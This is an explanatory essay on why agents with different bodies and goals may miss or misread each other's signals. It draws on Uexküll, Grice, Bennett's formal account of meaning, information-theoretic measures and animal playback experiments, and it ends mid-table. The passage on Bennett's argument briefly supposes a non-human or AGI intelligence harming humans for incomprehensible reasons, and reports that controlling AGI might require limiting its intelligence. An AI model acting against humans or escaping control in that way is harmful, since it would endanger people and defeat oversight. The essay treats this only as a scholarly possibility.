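# Communication Between Agents with Different Tasks, and Signals That One Party Cannot Read or Notice

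## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as an animal, a person or a computer program. Two agents can detect the same thing and interpret it differently, because what an agent makes of its surroundings depends on its body and on what it has to do to get by. Agents that live very differently may therefore have trouble communicating. Biologists, philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have all worked on this problem.

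The tick is a simple case. In *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, the Estonian-German biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1934) described how the female tick, after mating, climbs to the tip of a twig and waits. She is blind and deaf, and she drops when she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off. If she lands on something warm, she looks for a hairless spot, burrows in and drinks. If she lands on something cold, she has missed, and she climbs back up. A person walking under the twig gives off the same butyric acid but has no use for it. In a later translation of the same book, *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, Uexküll compares the tick, which picks out butyric acid from everything around her, to a gourmet who picks only the raisins out of a cake.

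When one stimulus reaches two agents, there are three possibilities:

- **Same meaning.** Two hungry people who have learned that a dinner bell announces food both head for the table.
- **Different meaning.** A ship's shadow passes over the seabed. Many sea urchins, Uexküll reported, move their quills just as they would against a hostile fish, while a diver looks up and sees a ship.
- **One-sided meaning.** The stimulus means something to one agent and nothing to the other, like butyric acid to the tick and the gourmet.

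In *Compression, The Fermi Paradox and Artificial Super-Intelligence* (2021), Michael Timothy Bennett, then at the Australian National University's School of Computing, argued that a non-human intelligence could send meaningful signals that humans take for mindless activity or never notice, and that some of those signals might be relevant to things humans care about a great deal.

### Worlds made of what matters

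Uexküll used *Umwelt*, the German word for environment, to mean the part of an animal's surroundings that matters to it. It consists of everything the animal perceives and everything it does, which Uexküll held to form one closed unit. He asked readers to picture a meadow with a soap bubble around each creature. For anyone who steps inside a bubble, many of the meadow's features disappear, while those biologically important to the creature remain and appear in new relationships.

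Sometimes an animal fails to notice even its deadliest enemy. The scallop has a hundred eyes, but it does not react to a starfish in full view as long as the starfish keeps still. According to Uexküll, those eyes respond only to movement at about a starfish's pace, not to shape or colour. Once the starfish moves, the scallop puts out tentacles that serve as organs of smell, and it swims away when they detect the enemy. Similarly, a jackdaw snaps at a grasshopper only when it hops. Uexküll first supposed that blades of grass break up the insect's outline, but he came to prefer the view that the jackdaw does not know the shape of a resting grasshopper at all, which would explain why so many insects play dead.

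He could observe only that the bird did not snap and the scallop did not stir. An animal's senses may not have registered the thing, or they may have registered it with no further effect. The difference matters for Bennett's argument, which concerns both what humans fail to notice and what they notice but find meaningless.

### Stimulus, signal and cue

A stimulus is anything an agent's senses or inputs can register, whether or not anyone sent it, so what is a stimulus for one agent may not be one for another. For example, *Multimodal Plant–Animal Communication* reviews experiments in which bumblebees learned to tell flowers apart by their electric fields, which people cannot sense.

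Biologists call a stimulus a signal if it exists because of its effect on a receiver. A cue also informs a receiver, but it does not exist for that purpose. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a tiger that scratches a tree trunk high up as a signal to other tigers that a big animal claims the territory. An injured deer's limp shows a wolf that the deer will be easy prey, but it is a cue because the deer does not limp for the wolf's benefit. The butyric acid on a mammal's skin is also a cue to the tick, although the older translation of Uexküll calls it a signal.

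Biologists often use a stricter definition from John Maynard Smith and David Harper's 2003 book *Animal Signals*, in which a signal alters the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receiver's response also evolved. Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, classifies cases by whether the sender's behaviour evolved to affect the receiver and whether the receiver's response evolved to be affected by it. With a signal, both did. With a cue, only the receiver's response did. When only the sender's behaviour did, as when one animal shoves another, Smit calls it coercion.

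Cues can turn into signals over time. A dog about to bite bares its teeth, and animals that noticed this could flee or threaten back before the attack. Smit recounts how selection then acted on both sides until tooth-baring became a threat display. Signals can also develop without genetic change, through individual learning and social transmission, according to the encyclopedia, which is why the term also fits human words.

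A signal may also reach parties it was not meant for. Radio traffic between two ships is still a signal when a stranger picks it up, although the stranger's reaction played no part in producing it. Bennett's argument is mostly about such eavesdroppers.

### What it is to mean something

Bennett's argument depends on a link between meaning and purpose, and the best-known philosophical account of that link is H. P. Grice's *Meaning* (1957). Grice first separated two senses of the verb "mean". In "those spots mean measles", the spots cannot mean measles unless the patient has measles, and nobody means anything *by* them. Grice called this natural meaning. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, even when the conductor is mistaken, and we can ask what somebody meant by them. Grice called this nonnatural meaning and set out to define it.

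Intending to make someone believe something is not enough to mean something. A man might leave another person's handkerchief near a murder scene so that the detective suspects its owner, but Grice denied that the man or the handkerchief thereby means anything. Adding that the audience should recognize the intention does not help much. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he intends her to believe that John is dead and to recognize that intention, but he has shown her that John is dead rather than told her.

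Grice identified the missing condition by comparing a photograph with a drawing. Suppose someone shows Mr X a photograph of another man being overfamiliar with Mrs X. The photograph would rouse Mr X's suspicions even if he had come across it by accident. A drawing of the same scene could be a doodle, so it would rouse his suspicions only if he realised that the person who drew it was trying to tell him something. For Grice, then, to mean something by an utterance is to intend it to produce an effect in an audience *by means of* the audience's recognition of that intention. A receiver who does not realise that anyone is trying to convey anything misses this kind of meaning.

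Smit notes that researchers still dispute whether only humans signal with intentions of this sort. Bennett's own notion of meaning is wider. He and Yoshihiro Maruyama had set it out earlier the same year in *Intensional Artificial Intelligence* (Bennett and Maruyama, 2021), where they acknowledge some similarity to Grice in their emphasis on intent. For them, though, meaning is what a stimulus implies for an agent's goals, and any phenomenon can have it. Butyric acid has meaning for a tick in this sense, even though no mammal intends anything by emitting it. They expect an agent to ignore an utterance that does not help it predict anything relevant to its goals.

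### Tasks and solutions

In Bennett's work, a task is the set of situations an agent faces, together with what counts as a correct response to them. Bennett holds that an organism's surroundings, its senses and limbs, and compulsions such as hunger and pain together specify a task. He draws on enactive cognition, the view that thinking arises from a body acting in an environment. He does not cite Uexküll, though their views are similar. A task can be as narrow or as broad as one likes, so living as a typical human can count as a single task.

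A solution is the rule or constraint by which an agent picks its responses. Bennett and Maruyama illustrate this with chess, which one could define by listing every legal game or by stating the rules. Both pick out the same games, but a player needs to grasp the rules, not just memorise a list of examples, to handle a new position. Agents facing the same task can therefore arrive at different solutions, and Bennett, who defines all of this formally, favours the solutions that rule out no more than they have to. In a longer companion paper, *Symbol Emergence and The Solutions to Any Task*, Bennett (2021) goes further and argues that a system of abstract symbols and the solution to a task are the same thing. If that is right, an agent's language is inseparable from its way of coping with its circumstances.

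### The argument in six steps

Bennett presented the argument about missed signals in a paper for a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general rather than specialised abilities. The paper, on pages 41 to 44 of the proceedings, is conceptual and reports no experiments.

Its starting point is the Fermi paradox, that extraterrestrial life seems likely and yet nobody has seen any sign of it. The physicist Enrico Fermi is said to have asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 (Universe Today, *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XI*). Bennett assumes, without claiming that it is true, that our part of space is home to some non-human intelligence. It emits signals in a medium that humans also use, such as radio, and it is neither trying to contact us nor hiding. Bennett then asks why we might have failed to identify or interpret those signals, and thinks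 the answer also bears on AGI, which would also involve communicating with something non-human.

He makes the case in a few paragraphs of continuous prose. Broken into steps, it goes like this:

1. **To understand a signal is to infer the sender's purpose.** Words carry more than sights and sounds. They carry intent, and a listener works out what someone means by constructing a rationale, a goal that would explain the behaviour. In a related paper, Bennett and Maruyama (2021), in *Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, add that choosing one response over others in a given situation reveals something of what the agent is after in general.

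2. **We infer purposes by assuming that others see the world as we do.** An observer supposes that the other party is pursuing much the same solution, then asks which subgoal would account for what it just did. Someone hunting for lost keys sees a friend point at the toaster and looks there, because pointing is what the searcher would do to help. Bennett and Maruyama call their version of this idea the mirror symbol hypothesis, since the same symbol is active when an agent performs an action and when it watches another perform it.

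3. **So communication needs roughly the same solution to roughly the same task.** Similar experience is not sufficient on its own. The two parties must also attach similar significance to that experience, in terms of what drives them.

4. **A non-human intelligence may face another task.** It may have other senses, other surroundings and other compulsions, and would then arrive at another solution.

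5. **So some of its signals may mean nothing to us, look insane or mindless, or escape attention.** Failing to translate a foreign language is a milder problem, because the listener at least knows that somebody is speaking. Bennett's point is that a solution also guides attention, so that whatever is irrelevant to an agent's compulsions may be filtered out before the agent is aware of it. For evidence that people do this he cites two psychological studies of how they ignore or suppress irrelevant information, one by Flowers, Warner and Polansky from 1979 and one by Zanto and Gazzaley from 2009.

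6. **Some of these signals may still imply things we care about.** The content itself would not interest us, but its consequences might. Bennett's example is an intelligence "destroying the humans because of incomprehensible reasons".

In the last step, a signal means nothing to us but still matters to us. Both can be true, as one of Grice's sample sentences shows: the spots meant nothing to the speaker, but to the doctor they meant measles. The speaker presumably cares about measles but doesn't connect the spots with it. A scallop facing a motionless starfish is in much the same position.

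Bennett allows that people could still measure how much information such a signal carries and look for correlations, even if they could not understand it. He adds that signals might also go unrecognised because a well-compressed message resembles random noise. For AGI, he concludes that a system with human-like senses, compulsions and surroundings might arrive at a solution close enough to ours for communication, but that guaranteeing control might also require deliberately limiting its intelligence.

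### Which steps are open to testing

Step 1 is partly a decision about what to call understanding, which no experiment can settle. It also raises the factual question of whether receivers who respond correctly to a signal do so by working out a purpose or in some simpler way. Step 2 is a psychological claim, and researchers can check how far people rely on their own outlook when they interpret others, and whether they can set it aside when the other party is plainly unlike them.

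Step 3, the claim that communication requires similar solutions, is best suited to experiment. An experimenter can measure how well pairs of agents communicate when their bodies, experience or goals differ, and can set those differences directly if the agents are artificial. Bennett writes that the two solutions must be "approximately" the same but gives no threshold, so an experimenter would first have to decide how much difference is too much.

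We have no extraterrestrials to study, so evidence for step 4 has to come from animals and artificial agents. So does evidence for step 5, where we can look for signals that other species or machines use and that people overlooked until someone found a way to detect them. The absence of detected signals from space can't settle the question, because we would have the same record whether we had missed a signal or none had been sent. Step 6 is only a claim that something is possible, so one clear case would establish it. We would need separate evidence to know how often it happens and how much the party that misses the signal loses.

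## When does a stimulus mean something to an agent?

Bennett (2021) argued that a stimulus means something to an agent if it bears on the agent's task. He later called this explanation too vague for engineers to use, and in *On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors* (2023) he rebuilt it on a mathematical formalism for artificial general intelligence. The formalism lets us ask which stimuli a given agent could miss, and why.

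### From states of the world to symbols

The formalism begins with the possible states of the world. A *declarative program* is a test that is true or false in each state, such as "butyric acid is present". An agent's *vocabulary* is a finite set of these programs. It represents the agent's brain, body and immediate surroundings, not words, so it covers what the agent can do as well as what it can sense.

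A much simplified tick has a vocabulary of three programs: *acid* (butyric acid is present), *warm* (the air is warm) and *drop* (the tick lets go of the twig). A *statement* is any set of programs that can all be true at once. The statement {acid, drop} is true when acid is present and the tick lets go, whether or not the air is warm. The *extension* of a statement, written Z, is the set of all statements that contain it, so it covers every way of filling in what the statement leaves open. The members of Z({acid}) are {acid}, {acid, warm}, {acid, drop} and {acid, warm, drop}.

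A task is then a triple ⟨S, D, M⟩:

- S is the set of *situations*, which are statements describing what the agent may face. For the tick, let S contain only {acid}.
- D is the set of *correct decisions*. A decision is a situation with more filled in, so it comes from the extension of S. The tick's correct decisions are {acid, drop} and {acid, warm, drop}.
- M is the set of *models*. A statement m is a model if Z(S) ∩ Z(m) = D. In other words, an agent that obeys m in the task's situations has all the correct decisions open to it and no others. Both {drop} and {acid, drop} qualify.

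A model is what the 2021 papers called a solution. To act, the agent picks a decision that lies in the extensions of both the situation it faces and some hypothesis. If the hypothesis is a model, the decision is guaranteed to be correct.

Of the tick's two models, {drop} is the *weaker* because it rules out less. Four statements contain {drop}, and only two contain {acid, drop}. *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* (2026) calls this weakness "freedom". Bennett argues that an agent learning from a few examples should choose the weakest model that fits them, because that model is the most likely to hold in new situations. His doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025), reports experiments on binary addition and multiplication in which models chosen for weakness generalised at 110–500% of the rate of models chosen for simplicity.

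A real tick that followed {drop} would let go all the time and starve. {drop} counts as a model here only because our task has no situation in which dropping is wrong. If we add the long wait on the twig, with programs for *no acid* and *hold on*, {drop} is no longer a model. The weakest model can therefore be wrong for a real agent if the task leaves out situations the agent faces.

Bennett had earlier equated symbol systems with solutions, but the 2023 paper treats a task itself as a symbol, in the sense used by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. For Peirce, a symbol consists of a sign (the word "pain"), a referent (the experience of pain) and an interpretant, which links the two and determines the sign's effect on whoever perceives it. In Bennett's account, a task's situations are signs, its correct decisions are the effects of those signs, and its models are interpretants.

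An organism has a vocabulary, experiences, symbols, feelings and preferences. Its experiences are tasks, each made up of situations it has met and what it decided in them. Its symbols are all the tasks that share at least one model with an experience. Its preferences assign a number to each symbol.

A situation *signifies* a symbol if it is one of that symbol's situations. If it signifies at least one symbol, it means something to the organism, that is, the organism can attach feelings to it. When a situation signifies several symbols, the organism uses the one it prefers most. For example, a school bell might signify both lunch and a fire drill, and a hungry pupil may respond to it as the lunch bell. Bennett leaves open what an organism does with a sign that means nothing to it.

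### Conditions for communication

One organism *affects* another if it causes the other to decide differently than it otherwise would have. The affected organism can then try to guess the other's goal. Under Bennett's rule for this guess, it considers all the goals that would explain the other's behaviour, keeps the ones it would most prefer itself, and picks the weakest of those. The rule still assumes that the two organisms are much alike.

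Each party can use such guesses to manipulate the other, and each can anticipate being manipulated. Bennett compares this to an iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which both players gain by co-operating but each is tempted to cheat. Repetition may make co-operation the rational choice, and it can produce the signalling conventions that we call language.

Bennett keeps the structure of Grice's definition of meaning but specifies the intended effect: the other organism should interpret the situation with a symbol roughly equivalent to the one that the first organism means. To comprehend each other's meaning, the two must satisfy five conditions:

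1. They can affect each other.
2. They have similar feelings.
3. They have similar experiences, so that each has symbols roughly equivalent to the other's.
4. They have similar preferences, which lead each to infer the other's intent correctly.
5. They are "reasonably performant": their preferences are rational, or no more irrational than natural selection tolerates.

Two symbols are *roughly equivalent* if the feelings, experiences and preferences that go with them are "in some sense" the same for both organisms. Bennett writes that it must be possible to measure this similarity and set a threshold for it, but he gives neither a measure nor a threshold.

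The thesis changes several of these definitions. A task becomes a pair of inputs and correct outputs, and the models become *policies*. An organism may now know some policies from birth as reflexes, whereas in 2023 all its symbols had to connect with its experience. This suits the tick, which presumably needs no practice to respond to butyric acid. The rule for when an input means something now uses "value" instead of feelings. Bennett also cuts the five conditions to three: the organisms must be able to affect each other, have similar experiences and have similar preferences. Symbols are now roughly equivalent if they "result in similar behaviour etc", and the thesis again sets no threshold for similarity.

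### Two ways to mean nothing

A stimulus can mean nothing to an agent because the agent senses it but would act the same way without it, or because the agent cannot sense it at all. A passer-by can see a surveyor's chalk marks on a pavement but would walk the same way if they were not there. The same passer-by cannot tell two flowers apart by their electric fields, as a bumblebee can.

In the case of the flowers, the passer-by's vocabulary is too small. The world can be in two different states in which every program in the vocabulary gives the same answer, so nothing the passer-by does can depend on which state it is. The thesis gives the example of a maze robot that can pivot right but not left, and so cannot form a statement about turning left. Bennett adds that every vocabulary is finite, because physics limits how much information a bounded system can hold, so every body must leave some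 distinctions out. The 2023 paper ends with an extreme case in which one organism's vocabulary contains nothing like what is in another's, so it cannot represent the other's intent.

The chalk marks are within the passer-by's vocabulary, and if we apply Bennett's rule literally, there is almost always a symbol that covers them, even though one seems to be missing. Suppose a squirrel has learned a single model, "run up the nearest tree", and now sees an aeroplane's vapour trail. We can define a task whose situations include the vapour trail, and whose correct decisions are whatever "run up the nearest tree" allows. That task shares a model with the squirrel's experience, so it counts as one of the squirrel's symbols, and the vapour trail is one of its signs. The same construction works for nearly anything the squirrel can register. It also works under the thesis's definition, where an organism's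 symbols include every task for which it knows a correct policy. Taken literally, then, the definitions make hardly anything meaningless to an agent except what its vocabulary cannot express.

Bennett can hardly have intended this, and his notion of affecting suggests a better test. In the thesis, part of an input affects an organism if the organism would have responded differently without it. By that test, the chalk marks mean nothing to the passer-by and the vapour trail means nothing to the squirrel. The test also gives us a way to measure meaning, by how much better or worse the agent does because it responded differently.

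### One flash, four agents

Suppose that a flash of light raises the probability of a fire from 5% to 50%. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in his 2010 book *Signals*, measured the information in a signal by how far it moves the probabilities of the possible states:

information = Σ P(state | signal) × log₂ [ P(state | signal) / P(state) ]

For "fire" the logarithm is log₂(0.5/0.05), or about 3.32. For "no fire" it is log₂(0.5/0.95), or about −0.93. Multiplying each by its weight of 0.5 and adding the results shows that the flash carries about 1.2 bits of information about the fire for anyone who sees it and knows these probabilities.

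Agent A can leave, for a loss of 1, or stay, for a loss of 10 if there is a fire and 0 otherwise. Without the flash, the expected loss from staying is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so A stays. After the flash, the expected loss from staying is 5, so A leaves. The flash reduces A's expected loss from 5 to 1, so its *decision value* for A is 4.

Agent B sees the same flash and draws the same conclusion about the fire, but its payoffs do not depend on fire. It might be a fireproof probe that counts passing cars. It keeps counting after the flash, so the flash has a decision value of 0 for it.

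Agent C has the same payoffs as A but cannot see the flash, so it stays where it is. Agent D needs fire, like an insect that breeds only in burnt wood. A trip reduces D's payoff by 1, and finding a fire adds 10. D stays at home without the flash because a trip would lose 0.5 on average, but sets off after the flash because the average becomes a gain of 4.

| Agent | Sees the flash? | What it does | Decision value of the flash |
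|---|---|---|---|
| A, harmed by fire | Yes | Leaves | 4 |
| B, indifferent to fire | Yes | Carries on | 0 |
| C, harmed by fire | No | Stays | 0, but seeing it would have saved 4 |
| D, needs fire | Yes | Goes to the fire | 4 |

The flash means different things to A and D, although it carries the same information and has the same value for both. If A sees D hurrying towards the fire and considers what would make A do the same, A may conclude that D is trying to rescue someone.

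The meaning is one-sided between A and B, and between A and C. But B loses nothing by ignoring the flash, while C stays in a place with an even chance of fire. C is the kind of agent Bennett had in mind when he argued that signals we miss may still bear on things we care about. C is also easier to help than B, because no instrument would make the flash matter to B. A vocabulary includes the agent's surroundings, so a light sensor wired to a bell would give C the distinction it lacks.

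A signal can carry information yet have no decision value, even for A alone. If a second flash raised the probability of fire from 50% to 99%, it would carry another 0.9 bits but be worth nothing to A, who would already be leaving.

The example also suggests why agents might lack a sense that would sometimes save them. Suppose the flash comes on one occasion in twenty. Seeing it is then worth 4/20 = 0.2 per occasion on average, so if growing and running an eye reduced the agent's payoff by more than that, the agent would do better without one.

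### Signals that start out meaningless

Skyrms's formula does not include payoffs. These are part of the *signalling game*, which he adopted from the philosopher David Lewis. A sender sees the state of the world and chooses a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. In the basic game, both players win if the act suits the state. The signals have no meaning at first, but Skyrms showed that in the simplest games, trial-and-error learning or natural selection can produce a convention in which each signal goes with one state and one act. Neither player has to work out the other's intentions, which is a problem for Bennett's claim that understanding a signal means inferring its sender's purpose.

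Skyrms also measured how much information a signal carries about acts. If the flash comes on one occasion in twenty and A leaves only then, the flash raises the probability that A leaves from 5% to 100%. It therefore carries log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information about A's act. It carries no information about B's act, because B does the same thing either way. We can therefore say that B has learned as much about the fire as A has but does not act on it, without calling the flash meaningless to B.

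### Scrambling the connection

The payoffs in the fire example are stipulated, so one could fairly ask who decides what an agent's goals are. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose that a system's information about its surroundings is meaningful if it helps the system to go on existing. They object that when a scientist assigns goals to a system, the resulting meaning is meaning for the scientist. They also reject the view that meaning comes from evolutionary history, because it leaves out anything that did not evolve. On that view, a small black spot refers to a fly for a frog because snapping at such spots fed the frog's ancestors.

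To find out whether a stimulus means something to an agent, we can imagine breaking the connection between the agent and its surroundings. If we moved birds that had hidden food to forests where they had hidden none, more of them would die within the year, so the birds had meaningful information about where they were. Rocks had next to none, because they would crumble no faster if we swapped them between fields.

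In symbols, let p(x, y) be the joint probability that the system is in state x and its environment in state y. A full scramble replaces this with p(x)p(y), which keeps each state as common as it was but removes every correlation between the two. Kolchinsky and Wolpert then let both versions run for a chosen length of time and compare the system's *viability*, V:

value of information = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

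The result can be negative. For example, a mutant bacterium that detected food and swam away from it would do better without the information. Viability here is the negative entropy of the system's states, which is high when the system stays within a small range of states, as a living body must.

We cannot tell from the value of the information which part of it matters. To find that part, they scramble less thoroughly, lumping some states of the environment together so that the system can no longer tell them apart. The *semantic information* is what remains in the version that keeps the least information while leaving viability unchanged.

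In their worked example, food lies in one of five places and the agent starts in the middle one. The agent knows exactly where the food is, which takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But it can eat from one place away, so the three middle places are all within reach from the start, and it does just as well if it treats them as one. Doing so leaves about 1.37 bits. The agent can tell the middle places apart but doesn't need to, as with the surveyor's chalk marks.

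A few bits of information can be very valuable. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a hamburger containing a million joules of energy in one of two places, and an agent that has time to reach only one of them. Learning which place takes a single bit and gains the agent half a million joules on average. At room temperature, acquiring a bit requires at least about 10⁻²¹ joules. But more information does not always improve survival. *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026) summarises a talk in which Maurizio Magarini reported that, in models of bacteria following chemical gradients, the best survival does not require the most information about the environment.

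The method can also pick out information that an agent carries but does not use. McGregor (2025), in *Embodied Sensorimotor (Hyper)intensionality*, notes that the carbon isotopes in an animal's tissues reflect which kinds of plant grow nearby, although as far as anyone knows the animal does not use this information. He also imagines that Alice swallows a capsule containing a written number, then hears the same number read out and multiplies it by 317. Her stomach and her brain carry equally good information about the number, but scrambling what she heard would make her answer wrong, while scrambling the writing in the capsule would not affect it.

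McGregor also finds a limitation. Once Alice has heard "245", her brain state determines the answer, 77,665, but she cannot give it until she has done the multiplication. The multiplication lets her answer at once, but it does not change the amount of semantic information. An agent might therefore take in everything it needs from a signal and still be unable to use it in time.

We can apply the test to the four agents if we assume that a fire might kill A or C and that D cannot reproduce without one. Scrambling the connection between the flash and the fire would shorten A's expected life. It would not affect B, and it would not affect C either, because C never had the information. The test measures what a system gains from information it has. To find out what C loses by missing the flash, we would have to supply the missing connection and see whether C lived longer.

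For D, the answer depends on whether "going on existing" refers to a single insect or its lineage. Scrambling might help the individual, since it would meet fewer fires, but it would be disastrous for the lineage. People also care about many things that have little to do with survival. The photograph of his wife with another man would upset Grice's Mr X, but he would probably live just as long without seeing it.

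Kolchinsky and Wolpert concede that the scientist chooses the viability function too, but they argue that the function applies to any physical system, that almost every goal requires continuing to exist, and that the function may one day be derivable from a system's own dynamics. McGregor allows any measure of performance to replace the viability function. With that change, the method fits Mr X and agrees better with decision value, but someone must again decide what counts as doing well.

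### Is the gap true by definition?

If "meaningful" just means "relevant to the agent's goals", then Bennett's conclusion that agents with different goals find different things meaningful is true by definition, and no experiment could disprove it.

That is a fair criticism of the claim that one-sided meaning is possible, which we showed with an invented agent, B. The definition does not tell us how often a stimulus means something to one agent but not to another. Agents with different tasks may still have much in common. Bennett notes that other species also have to eat, sleep and reproduce, and a forest fire matters to nearly everything that lives in the forest. We have to find out in each case whether two agents treat a stimulus alike.

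A more serious difficulty is that Bennett's conditions do not separate what a stimulus means to me from what I know about its meaning for you. Uexküll worked out what butyric acid means to a tick without sharing the tick's urge to drink mammals' blood. The 2023 conditions require similar feelings and experiences, and he and the tick had neither. A defender of Bennett could answer that these are conditions for communication, and that Uexküll was not communicating with the tick. But Bennett's argument about missed signals is mostly about eavesdroppers, and Uexküll was in much the same position.

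Another possible answer is that Uexküll wanted to explain how ticks live, so the acid was relevant to his own goal. This is true, but it weakens the argument. A curious agent has some reason to attend to anything it can register, so the only stimuli that cannot mean anything to it are those outside its vocabulary. The literal reading of Bennett's definitions led to the same conclusion. A curious agent will still overlook things because its attention is limited, but it can redirect that attention. The vocabulary gap is the more robust part of the argument, although instruments can often narrow the gap.

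The missing threshold also makes the condition untestable unless someone measures the similarity of the agents' symbols separately. Otherwise, we can explain any failure to communicate by saying that the symbols were not equivalent enough, and any success by saying that they were. The thesis's wording, "similar behaviour", is easier to apply, but A and D are a problem for it. If A shouts "Fire!" on its way out, D learns what it wants to know and heads the other way, so the two behave very differently. In Bennett's terms, D has not interpreted the shout as A intended, but in Skyrms's terms, the shout has conveyed everything A knew about the fire.

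In simple cases, we can calculate how similar two agents' payoffs must be for one agent's signal to be useful to the other. Suppose that A calls out when it sees the flash, and that a neighbour who cannot see the flash has the same payoffs as A except for the loss from leaving. If the neighbour would lose less than 0.5 by leaving, it will have left already, because it would lose 0.5 on average by staying even without a warning. If it would lose more than 5 by leaving, it should stay even after the warning. The call is therefore useful to the neighbour if its loss from leaving is between half of A's and five times A's. If the flash raised the probability of fire only to 20%, the upper limit would fall from 5 to 2. So communication probably requires no single degree of similarity, because the similarity needed depends on the signal and on what is at stake.

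For more complicated agents, researchers would have to find the threshold by experiment, much as they have already done for noise in a simulation. In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) simulated a forager that burns fuel as it moves and changes direction only when its sensor detects food. They added errors to the new direction at 200 levels of noise and simulated 10,000 lives at each level. The errors made little or no difference to the forager's expected lifetime up to a critical level of noise, beyond which it fell sharply. They call this level the semantic threshold, and could also derive it from the sensor's geometry. A similar experiment on communication would vary the difference between two agents' goals instead of the noise, and record where signals from one stop helping the other. *The Physics of Life*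 (2025) describes synthetic cells as a possible laboratory version, since researchers can program them to send chemical signals and observe whether the signals change what the receiving cells do.

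## Do animals read the same signal in the same way?

If a stimulus gets its meaning from an animal's task, animals should respond to the same call in similar ways when their tasks are similar, and often in different ways when they are not. Biologists test this mainly with playback experiments, in which they play a recorded call through a loudspeaker and compare how the animals respond to it with how they respond to a control sound. This comparison applies Bennett's notion of affecting.

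A playback experiment can show that two species respond alike, but not why. The species may share a task, they may have inherited the response from a common ancestor, or the sound may be one that most animals find hard to ignore.

### A call against cuckoos

Cuckoos are brood parasites, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave those birds, called hosts, to raise the chicks. When a superb fairy-wren, a small Australian songbird, sees a cuckoo threatening its nest, it makes a whining call, and other birds rush in to mob the cuckoo. Feeney, Kennerley and colleagues (2025), in *Learned use of an innate sound-meaning association in birds*, studied how many other hosts do the same.

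They compared the calls that 26 host species make at brood parasites with those they make at predators on the ground. They built a statistical classifier from the calls of the fairy-wren and two Eurasian leaf warblers, and it correctly classified 59 of these three species' 60 parasite calls and all 57 of their predator calls. When they applied it to the other species, they found 21 in all with a distinct whine for brood parasites. The last common ancestor of these 21 species lived about 53 million years ago.

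The team then placed models near the nests of fairy-wrens and white-browed scrubwrens for five minutes at a time. The models included a cuckoo, a snake, a falcon and a harmless honeyeater. Fairy-wrens whined at the cuckoo 459 times on average, and no more than 51 times at any other model. Scrubwrens whined at the cuckoo 214 times on average, and no more than 8 times at any other model. Recordings of the whine also drew more birds than recordings of the ordinary alarm call, and drew them closer. On average, 2.1 scrubwrens came within two metres of the loudspeaker when it played the whine, and 0.7 when it played the alarm call.

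Next, the researchers played calls from one continent to birds on the other. Birds at nests in Australia heard whines from their own species, a neighbouring species and a Chinese species they could never have met. Two host species in China heard the equivalent set. The birds generally approached foreign whines as readily as those of their own species, and more readily than a control sound.

*Unlearned adaptive responses to heterospecific referential alarm calls in two bird species* points out that it is hard to tell whether an adult bird's response is innate, because adults can learn what their neighbours' calls mean. No fairy-wren has heard a Chinese prinia, but it might generalise from the whines it knows. The team therefore also played fairy-wren whines in North America, where no bird is known to whine at brood parasites. Birds of various species approached the whines about as often as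 they approached the alarm call of the local yellow warbler. The yellow warblers themselves did not respond differently to the recordings, even to the harmless song of a wood thrush, so we can't conclude anything from their behaviour.

Fairy-wrens with no experience of cuckoos learn to make the whining call at them only after watching other birds do it. But the response to hearing the call appears to be innate, so a listener can respond correctly without working out the caller's purpose, as in Skyrms's signalling games.

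### What people hear in other animals' calls

People can also pick up something from the calls of other species. Schwartz and Gouzoules (2022), in *Humans read emotional arousal in monkey vocalizations*, played people pairs of calls from young rhesus macaques and asked which monkey was more aroused, or worked up. They measured the arousal behind each call independently, using stress hormones for soft calls known as coos and the intensity of the aggression for screams. Both the 113 listeners with no experience of macaques and the 12 researchers and care staff who worked with macaques did better than chance.

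People can even interpret some bird calls. *Humans can identify reward-related call types of chickens* covers a species that makes sounds with a different organ from ours, the syrinx, though it also works by vibrating in a stream of air. Excitement can tighten the muscles around the vocal organ, which changes the airflow and therefore the sound. Vertebrates have also kept much the same stress responses as they evolved, so *Age, empathy, familiarity, domestication and call features enhance human perception* argues that arousal should sound similar across species. Experience also plays a part in how well people recognize it.

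In Grice's terms, a strained voice means distress the way spots mean measles. A listener can recognise the distress without knowing what the monkey wants or what upset it. People and macaques therefore share part of the meaning of a scream, possibly because their voices work alike. *Humans recognize affective cues in primate vocalizations* considers two explanations: how closely a species is related to us and how similar its calls sound to ours. These are hard to separate because close relatives tend to sound alike.

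### One call, different uses

The male túngara frog of Central America calls to attract females. In the early 1980s, Merlin Tuttle and Michael Ryan showed that frog-eating bats use the same call to find the male and eat him. The female frog and the bat both learn where the male is, but the female goes there to mate and the bat goes there to feed. The call is a signal to the female and, in effect, a cue to the bat. Similarly, Marton, Fülöp and colleagues (2019), in *Host alarm calls attract the unwanted attention*, found that the alarm calls of host birds can attract the common cuckoo.

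The same call can also mean different things to two populations of one species. The greater honeyguide, an African bird that eats beeswax, leads people to bees' nests. The people subdue the bees with smoke, open the nest and take the honey, leaving wax for the bird. To attract a guide, Hadza honey hunters in northern Tanzania whistle a melody, while Yao honey hunters in northern Mozambique give a loud trill followed by a grunt. *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism* (Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg, 2016) reports an experiment in Mozambique in which the Yao call raised the chance that a bird would guide the caller from about 33% to 66%.

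Spottiswoode and Wood (2023), in *Culturally determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides*, then tested both calls in both countries. They simulated 75 half-hour honey-hunting trips in Tanzania and 77 fifteen-minute trips in Mozambique. On each trip they played one of the two calls or, as a control, the sound of a honey hunter calling out his own name.

| Sound played | Trips on which a bird offered to guide, Tanzania | Trips on which a bird offered to guide, Mozambique |
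|---|---|---|
| Hadza whistle | 81.5% | 25.9% |
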